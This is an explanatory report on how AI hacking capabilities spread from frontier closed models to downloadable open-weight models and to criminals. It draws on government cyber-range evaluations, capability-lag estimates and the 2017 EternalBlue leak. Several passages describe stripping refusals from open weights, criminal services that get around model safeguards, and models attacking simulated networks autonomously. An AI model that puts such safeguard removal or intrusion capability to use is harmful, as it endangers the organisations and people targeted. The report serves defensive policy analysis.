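# How the hacking abilities of advanced AI spread to smaller actors, and how much time that leaves to respond

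## What is spreading, and to whom?

Hacking means getting into a computer system without the owner's permission, usually to steal, spy, extort or destroy. Small-time hacking has always been common, but finding new flaws in well-defended software and taking over whole networks used to require a skilled team. Most such teams worked for intelligence services, the companies that supply them, or the better-organised criminal groups. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, can now do much of that work. Only a few large developers build them, but the same abilities later appear in cheaper models, in models that anyone can download, and in products that criminals sell to one another.

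In its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, rated it "highly likely" that AI tools would give intrusion abilities to a wider range of states and non-state groups. By November 2026 the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, was warning of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Horne blamed old flaws that everyone had put up with and that attackers could now find and use on a huge scale, rather than new forms of attack invented by AI. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

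### One flaw, from discovery to attack

Suppose a company sells file-sharing software to a few thousand small businesses, and nine years ago one of its programmers made a mistake in the code that checks who is logging in. Nobody noticed. The mistake is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker could use. To do harm with it, somebody has to find it and then build an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. Many flaws only crash a program, and turning a promising one into reliable access can be harder than finding it.

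A software flaw is a zero-day as long as the company that makes the software does not know about it or has no fix for it yet. Whoever finds it can report it, sell it or secretly use it. A zero-day is very valuable to an attacker because almost every copy of the software is vulnerable to it.

If the finder reports the vulnerability, the company writes a patch, a software update that removes it, and publishes the patch with a notice describing the problem. This announcement, called the disclosure, protects customers who install the patch but puts the rest at greater risk, because attackers can read the notice and get a good idea where to look. They then only need to find systems that haven't been updated. Even hackers with state links often got in through flaws whose patches the victims had been slow to install, according to Martin's description of the NCSC's 2026 annual report.

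An attacker who has broken into one server at a small business usually still has to look around, move to other machines (specialists call this lateral movement), find valuable data and steal it. A ransomware gang will also, or instead, encrypt the victim's files and demand payment for restoring them. A model may be good at one of these stages and poor at another.

### What made serious hacking scarce

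Finding a zero-day in a mature product means searching through a lot of other people's code for a mistake that its authors and testers all missed. Few people have the skill, and those who do may need weeks or months. Much of the work is tedious, and many searches find nothing, so somebody has to pay them even when they have no results. This scarcity protected people. The small businesses in the invented case were safe for nine years mostly because nobody with the skill thought they were worth the effort.

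An AI agent is a model given tools and a goal, so that it can plan, act, check the result and try again without a person directing each step. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* describes one, Claude Mythos Preview, from the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic said the model could identify zero-days and turn them into fully working exploits by itself, and had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in major operating systems and web browsers.

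Such an agent supplies skill and labour directly. It also saves time, because one operator can run many copies. Attackers still need money, but they now spend it on computing instead of salaries. The agent does not supply a motive to attack, a way to launder the proceeds, or a willingness to risk prison. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue it.

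### Knowledge, tools, and the ability to make tools

"Hacking ability" can mean several things, and they spread in different ways.

Knowledge of how a flaw or technique works spreads easily through talks and technical write-ups, but using it takes skill. A finished tool, such as a working exploit, takes much less skill to use, but it stops working on victims once they install the patch, and a user who does not understand it cannot repair it. The ability to produce new tools on demand remains useful after a patch. Until recently, only trained people had this ability, so it spread only as fast as people could learn, change employers or sell their services. A capable model puts some of it into a form that others can rent or copy.

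The categories overlap a little. Someone who gets a well-made tool can take it apart and learn from it, so knowledge spreads along with tools.

### Smaller actors, and the kinds of help they get

"Smaller actors" are individuals, criminal groups, hackers for hire and small firms, as opposed to national governments and large firms. Their skills vary widely. In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* sorted attackers into three tiers and estimated how much AI would help each tier over the following two years. Its scale, from lowest to highest, was minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

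| Kind of attacker | Phishing and other deception | Malware and exploits | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal |
| Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Uplift | Minimal | Minimal |
| Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Significant, from a low base | Moderate, from a low base | None |

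The estimates are now out of date, but the layout is still useful. Smaller actors fill the whole bottom row and part of the middle one, which groups organised crime with capable states. The qualification "from a low base" is important because a novice can gain a great deal from a model and still be less dangerous than an expert working without one.

In early 2024, the analysts expected AI to help mostly with deceiving people, for instance by writing a convincing email in good English. They thought the more advanced uses would take expertise, equipment, time and money, so mainly states could carry them out. That view has held up less well than their suggestion that these requirements might matter less as more sophisticated models spread.

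AI can help attackers in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A model may help a novice do something that was previously out of reach, which increases the number of attackers. It may speed up an expert, which increases the number of attacks but not the number of attackers. Or it may choose and carry out the steps itself, without a human, so the supply of skilled people no longer limits either number. In May 2025 the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. Models have already exceeded that forecast in 2026 tests on simulated networks.

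The same assessment predicted that skilled criminals would work on getting around the protections on AI models and sell the result as a service to novices, hackers for hire and hacktivists. A novice who buys that service doesn't need to be skilled at handling models.

### Models behind a service, and models anyone can download

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Whoever holds the file can largely control how the model is used.

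The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file containing the model's weights and lets people use the model only through its own service. Every request passes through that service, so the developer can look for signs of misuse, refuse a request, ban an account, or withdraw the model. These measures, along with training the model to refuse harmful requests, are called safeguards. They are imperfect, but they let the developer limit misuse after the model is released.

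The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own or rented machines, and change it. The developer never receives users' requests, so it can't monitor them and has no accounts to ban. The published model has been trained to refuse some requests, but users can remove those refusals by altering the weights.

Nor can the developer take a published model back. It can delete its own download page, but it does not know how many copies exist or where they are, and it has no means of switching them off. A safer version does not solve this either. People install a security patch because they want the protection, whereas somebody who downloaded a model to attack others has every reason to keep the old one. (A thief who copied a closed model's weights would create much the same situation without the developer's consent.)

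According to the NCSC assessment, capable open models probably make it easier to build specialised tools for defence as well as attack. The analysts also expected most attackers below the top rank of states to rely on commercial and open models, either as they are or repurposed. Smaller actors' hacking abilities therefore depend more on what others have released than on what they could build themselves.

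### The 2017 leak

Powerful hacking tools have leaked before. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built an exploit, known as EternalBlue, for a flaw it had found in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, according to CCDCOE's *WannaCry (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, which led to the WannaCry ransomware attack (Fortune, 2017).

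That day was 12 May, when WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself from machine to machine, hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) gives the fullest account of the harm to one victim, the National Health Service (NHS) in England. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices, and the other 46 reported disruption without infection, for example because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 or more appointments, and five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The harm could have been worse if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" that evening, which stopped the program from locking further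 devices.

NotPetya followed in June. It used the same leaked exploit and looked like ransomware, but it permanently destroyed data. The White House later blamed the Russian military and called the attack "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), although the security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

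The worldwide loss totals are unaudited and best read as orders of magnitude. Johnson (2017), in *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack*, reported one security firm's estimate of more than $1 billion for WannaCry's first four days. *Top 5 most notorious cyberattacks*, a later round-up by the security company Kaspersky, gives $4–8 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

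The episode is an imperfect precedent for spread to smaller actors, because the leak seems to have given an American capability mainly to two other states, and the smaller parties were mostly victims. Russia's military was behind NotPetya. For WannaCry, Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* lists North Korea's Lazarus Group as the unconfirmed suspect and notes that two North Koreans were indicted. Three days after WannaCry began, Fortune (2017) quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blaming governments for stockpiling exploits that then leak.

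WannaCry is better evidence about defenders. Microsoft's patch was about two months old when the attack began, and NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent critical alerts in March and April urging organisations to install patches. Yet every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported Windows. Most of the infected devices ran a version that Microsoft still supported, so a fix was available. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts on site, and none had passed.

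### Commercial spyware

Spyware, software that secretly monitors a phone or computer, has spread more slowly but is in some ways a closer parallel. Many states now buy hacking capabilities instead of developing and maintaining them in-house (Chatham House, 2024). According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), sellers offer hacking for hire, ready-made services and individual exploits, and their customers include criminal groups as well as governments. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 entities in 42 countries involved in the spyware market.

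Government use of spyware has grown steadily. In April 2023 the NCSC estimated that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade (The Record, *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*). By 2026 its estimate was 100 (SC Media, *UK intelligence warns of widespread commercial spyware access by governments*). The United States' blacklisting of the Israeli firm NSO Group did little to stop this, because governments turned to other suppliers (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2023). In Greece, government operators used a rival product, Predator, against a journalist and an opposition leader.

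Like the developer of a closed-weight model, a spyware vendor sells customers an ability they lack, and can in principle choose those customers and cut them off. An iPhone exploit kit named Coruna shows how that control can fail. According to *Coruna* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group first caught parts of the kit in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians. By the end of the year, a profit-seeking group operating from China had put it on a large number of fake finance websites to steal from visitors with vulnerable iPhones. The mobile security company iVerify, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), called this the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones.

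Less than a year after it was first seen, a tool of the kind that states pay for had reached ordinary thieves. Google's researchers do not know how it changed hands, though they suspect a market in second-hand exploits. They add that several groups now have techniques they can adapt to newly found flaws.

### What changes when the thing spreading is a model

Coruna does not work against the latest version of the iPhone's software, and EternalBlue did not work against patched machines. Such tools lose their value once the flaws they exploit are patched, but a model that can look for new flaws stays useful after any single patch. It can still gradually become less useful if defenders use equal or better models to find the same flaws first and then install the fixes.

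They have a real chance to do so, because a general-purpose model is useful to defenders as well as attackers. EternalBlue was of little use to a hospital, but a model that finds flaws is useful to anyone who writes software. Martin reports that the volunteers and companies behind Linux, the widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a single month of 2026. The same generality makes the spread harder to control, because downloading a model that is good at programming doesn't reveal a person's purpose the way asking for spyware does, and most people who download one have legitimate reasons.

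The adaptation buffer is the period between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, in which society can prepare. The capability lag, which is the time between a closed-weight model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, gives a rough estimate of the buffer's length. If a closed model first solves some hacking test in January and a downloadable one does so in October, the lag on that test is nine months. Smaller actors may get the ability sooner than the lag suggests, by misusing a closed model, or later, because running a large model takes hardware and some competence.

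The other interval is the time to exploit, which runs from a vulnerability's disclosure, or its patch, to its first known use in an attack. The true interval may be shorter, because earlier attacks can go undetected. For a zero-day that attackers are already using, there is no interval. In May 2025 the NCSC said the time to exploit was usually days and expected AI to shorten it further. AI probably doesn't explain all of the decline, because the NCSC had already described the interval as shrinking in January 2024, when it expected models to give most attackers only modest help with exploits.

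Neither clock measures how long defenders take to install a patch once they have it. In 2017, much of the NHS had still not installed a patch after two months and repeated warnings.

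## How soon do downloadable models match the frontier at hacking?

Most public measurements of AI hacking ability come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its July 2026 study, found that closed-weight models had consistently performed best and put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind. Later estimates also fall within that range, but each covers very few models and the tests differ considerably.

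### What the best closed models can do

AISI uses two kinds of test. Narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. Cyber ranges are simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish without human help.

Most of the published comparisons include a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover the initial break-in.

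No model had completed the range before April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 runs. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

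A well-run company would be a harder target than The Last Ones. The test network has no human defenders or defensive software, and models face no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. Its builders also deliberately included a workable route through it.

AISI therefore built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted attack route (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI wanted to test whether models can "autonomously discover and exploit an attack path" in such a network (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

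On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models could compromise Zero Energy, one of its cyber ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

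Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that limit the result: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's service would therefore get less out of it. But safeguards would not hold back users of an equally capable open-weight model, so a test without them is a fair preview of what those users would have. The lack of defenders is a bigger gap in the evidence, because a 15-hour attack gives an alert security team plenty of time to notice something.

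A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, also saw a large improvement. Its FrontierCyber test suite gives models concrete security objectives on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite", so frontier models still have some room to improve, at least on real products.

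### Turning scores into months

A score on a range does not by itself show how far behind another model is in time. To get the capability lag, an evaluator compares release dates:

*lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed-weight model with an equal score*

The subtraction is trivial. The hard part is deciding what counts as an equal score, and on which test.

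In a July 2026 study, AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, that it considered candidates for the best available. It gave them 70 narrow tasks: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, and each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

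GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. Their results were similar at all four levels of difficulty.

AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, ten times each, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. That makes the lag a little under seven months, the upper end of the study's headline range of four to seven months.

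The same model is four months behind on one test and almost seven on the other. AISI trusts the narrow tasks more because it has many more of them than ranges. It also notes that a model may stall on a range because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. A model that plans better might get further without knowing more about security.

DeepSeek V4-Pro fits the headline estimate of four to seven months less well. On the narrow tasks it matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed-weight model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on that test is more than seven months. The estimate therefore describes only GLM-5.2. That is reasonable for warning defenders, since an attacker who can download any model will pick the best one,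 but it means both ends of the range depend on one model from one company.

AISI's internal tests found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged the frontier by six to ten months. The gap has probably narrowed since then, but the later range overlaps slightly with this one, and it is based on so few models that a single strong or weak release could shift the estimate by a month or two.

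### Kimi K3 and the gap in exploit-building

The next Chinese model, Kimi K3, arrived within weeks. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released it as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI tested the model with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and they published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July.

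They relied largely on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model is told about each flaw and has to build an exploit for it, so the test measures the ability to exploit flaws, not the ability to find them. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

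Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap was starker at the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 achieved on none of the 41 flaws and the most capable models achieved on an average of 20. An exploit that stops short of this stage is of little use to an attacker, so the overall score on this test makes Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

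On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

The joint assessment compares levels of ability but does not estimate the lag in months, which would depend heavily on the milestone chosen. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April and Kimi K3 first did so in July, a lag of just over three months. But Kimi K3 had not matched the reliability of the best closed models of July, which succeeded in 6 or 7 runs out of 10. Kimi K3 had also not reached arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench.

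Both bodies called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 restricted which tests they could run. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, but scored the other models on a wider set of tasks. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do.

Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on exploits, though the shortfall did not last long. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, might explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a developer who trained a model on Claude's answers would get plenty of ordinary programming and very little exploit-building. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot had put less work into exploit-building.

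### The gap at the end of 2026

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag by another method, combining many hacking tests into a single index and finding when the closed-weight frontier was at the open model's score. Its *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the highest-ranked open-weight model on the index, six to seven months behind the frontier.

On 8 December, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. AISI found them about equal and concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published its weights in November, so the lag is about four months to the service and five to the weights.

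Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on Doing Life, a test range consisting of a small corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Neither model compromised another network, Zero Energy. None of these networks had human defenders, and AISI warned that success on the two versions of Doing Life did not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

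Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. With 3 successes in 10, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. With 2 in 10 it runs from about 3% to 56%. The scores are what one would expect from two equally good models, but Mythos 5 could still be clearly better, or clearly worse. (The Zero Energy result is much firmer. Twelve successes in 12 put GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate above roughly 73%, under the conditions of that test.)

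The published estimates for hacking look like this:

| Source and date | Open-weight model | Closed-weight match | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models of January–September 2025 | Frontier models | Not specified | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
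| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 70 narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Frontier at the time | Index of many tests | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | Three new ranges | 4–5 months |

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind the frontier in hacking than in general ability. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026, two or three months less than their lag in hacking. That difference is small, and the two indexes use different sets of tests, but it is consistent with Kimi K3's weak results on exploits.

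### Was Mythos a jump?

All the lag estimates depend on how fast the frontier was moving, and people disagreed about that in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It gave the model first to selected companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their own software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of tests and had been released without leading to a catastrophe.

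In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into an index. It then compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, the evidence that both models beat the trend is stronger than the evidence for the size of the difference between them.

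According to Epoch AI, some of the early comparisons behind the sceptics' view used an internal version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to companies in April was much stronger. The best models were also already close to the highest possible score on several of the tests, which left little room for differences to show. Newer and harder tests, including ExploitBench, separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5.

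The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model could explain the rise, but so could more spending on searching. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and anyone who suddenly spends that much on searching will find more vulnerabilities, even with an older model.

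Some evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding software vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners over their code before it was scanned with Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a known flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large body of code. However, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers.

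Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. The evidence seems to support this. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw, and the ranges test whole attacks, so neither measures flaw-finding alone. If open-weight models were already fairly good at spotting flaws in early 2026, then smaller actors had that ability sooner than a lag of four to seven months implies, but had to wait for the ability to turn flaws into working exploits.

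### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread in the table comes from differences between the tests. In both of AISI's July comparisons, the open-weight model was further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. Small weaknesses add up over a long attack. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time will complete all 32 in only about one run in five (0.95³² ≈ 0.19), while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete them in almost three out of four. This calculation is simplified, since a model can retry a failed step, but it shows how two models that look nearly equal on short tasks can be far apart on a long attack. It also shows how a modest improvement in an open-weight model can suddenly allow it to complete whole attacks, as happened between GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July.

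Token limits can also change the result. A model that fails within 2.5 million tokens might succeed with 50 million, and a criminal has no reason to stop at the evaluator's limit. AISI repeated its narrow-task comparison with 50 million tokens per task and the full set of 96 tasks, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed-weight ones. On The Last Ones, it used a single limit of 100 million tokens. Open-weight models are often much cheaper to run, so comparing models at equal cost rather than equal tokens would probably show a shorter lag.

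Test results also depend on how much effort evaluators put into getting the best performance out of a model. This work, called elicitation, can involve better instructions, better tools and further training. AISI did no special elicitation on the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Someone who downloads a model can spend months improving the set-up around it, and can retrain the model itself. The lag at release therefore probably overstates how long defenders have before somebody gets a given level of performance out of an open-weight model.

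The lag also depends on which release date is used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about four months behind Mythos 5 when it launched as a service, and about five months behind when its weights were published. Both dates are legitimate, because anyone with an account could use the model from October, but Moonshot kept control of it until November.

Closed-weight models have the same problem. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies on 7 April 2026, and had an earlier version in-house before that. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI launched it. AISI treats Mythos 5 as the frontier of June, but notes that it is not Anthropic's most capable model. A government that wants to know how long ago an ability first existed anywhere should count from the internal version, which makes the lag longer. A company that cannot get the restricted model has less time than either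 figure, because it starts preparing only when it gets access to a comparable model.

AISI and CAISI tested closed-weight models with safeguards disabled, which is the right way to measure what a model is capable of. But most customers only get the version with safeguards, and for them an open-weight model that refuses nothing may be as useful for hacking as a closed-weight model, or more useful.

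Every estimate in the table measures how long ago a closed model first matched a given open-weight model. Defenders usually want to know how long it will take before anyone can download a model as good as today's best closed one. The two figures agree only if the frontier moves steadily. Suppose closed models score 10 in January, 11 in February and 12 in March, then jump to 20 in April. An open-weight model that scores 12 in June has a lag of three months. But if open-weight models then gain one point a month, they will not reach 20 until the following February, ten months after the closed model did.

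In July 2026 the frontier had just made such a jump. AISI had found that GLM-5.2 matched models from before Mythos Preview, but it cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the latest advances. Five months later, results showed that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is modestly better than Mythos Preview. If that ordering also holds on AISI's new ranges, a model with roughly the abilities Anthropic had restricted in April was available for download in November, about seven months later. That would mean the jump widened the gap slightly at most.

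OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the lag is four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach the current closed-weight frontier during 2027. The wait could be longer if GPT-6.2 Astra turns out to be another jump. Nobody has shown an open-weight model completing Zero Energy.

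A downloadable model that matches the frontier may also be too large to run on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card reached frontier performance within a year. That estimate covers general ability, not hacking, but it suggests that someone with only a gaming PC has to wait longer than someone who can rent large machines.

### A steady gap still means rising ability

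A stable lag can sound reassuring, as if the situation were under control. It only means that open-weight models are improving about as fast as closed ones did a few months earlier. If *C(t)* is the ability of the best closed-weight model at time *t*, and the lag *L* is constant, then the best open-weight model has ability

*O(t) = C(t − L)*

When *C* rises, *O* rises by the same amount, *L* months later.

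The rate of increase is harder to estimate than the lag. Tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*, a secondary account, reports that AISI had estimated AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. Figures like these usually refer to a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need for them. Lyptus Research, whose test results went into Epoch AI's index, has measured time horizons for hacking. A doubling of the time horizon need not mean twice as many successful attacks or twice as much damage.

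Taking the two figures at face value, a doubling every eight months multiplies the length of tasks that models can handle by about 2.8 in a year, and a doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by almost 6. Open-weight models improve at the same rate if their lag stays constant. Faster doubling also widens the gap in ability, even if the lag in months doesn't change. With a five-month lag, the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the best open one at the slower rate, and about twice as long at the faster rate.

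Open-weight models' scores on hacking tests have risen a lot. In CAISI's published results for an earlier generation, DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) scored 26.7% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in web applications, and Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) scored 50.5%. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, scores rose from 16.7% to 40%. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 of the 32 steps in June 2026, and Kimi K3 averaged 17 in July and completed the attack once. By the autumn, Kimi K3.1 Pro was completing attacks on a range with better security.

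Benchmarks can exaggerate this kind of progress. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, or the model's training data may have included the older ones or public write-ups of them. Open-weight models could benefit in the same way, so a rising score on an old test may partly reflect familiarity. This concern applies less to Zero Energy and AISI's other new ranges, which the models could not have seen before.

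The risk to a small company depends on what attackers can run against it and how secure its software is. OpenAI having a model several months ahead of Moonshot's helps the company only if someone uses the better model in those months to find and fix the company's flaws.

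## By what routes do these abilities reach smaller actors?

Almost no smaller actor could train a model like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. A criminal group gets one when someone else publishes it, sells access to it or fails to guard it. These routes differ in how long the user has to wait and whether anyone can later cut off access. Evaluators have measured what downloadable models can do and roughly what they cost to run, but the public record on stolen models and criminal services consists of a few cases and many advertisements.

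### Why an ability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of how abilities spread. A developer spends an amount of money *i* on computing power for training, which buys *b* operations, and those operations produce a model with performance *p*:

*b = f_h(i)* and *p = f_a(b)*, so *p = f_a(f_h(i))*

The function *f_h* improves as chips get cheaper, and *f_a* improves as better algorithms get more out of the same computing. Each year, both improvements lower the price of a given level of performance, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). They also raise the performance that a given budget buys, so the richest developers reach new abilities first, while others are still catching up with the old ones (the performance effect).

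By their figures, the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and between 2012 and 2022 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of image recognition every nine months. Together, these cut the cost of training by a factor of 2^(1/2) × 2^(12/9), or about 3.6, each year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $28 million after one year and $8 million after two. This is only an illustration, since the algorithm figure is for image recognition rather than hacking, but the cost of matching OpenAI's language model GPT-3 fell at a similar pace. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

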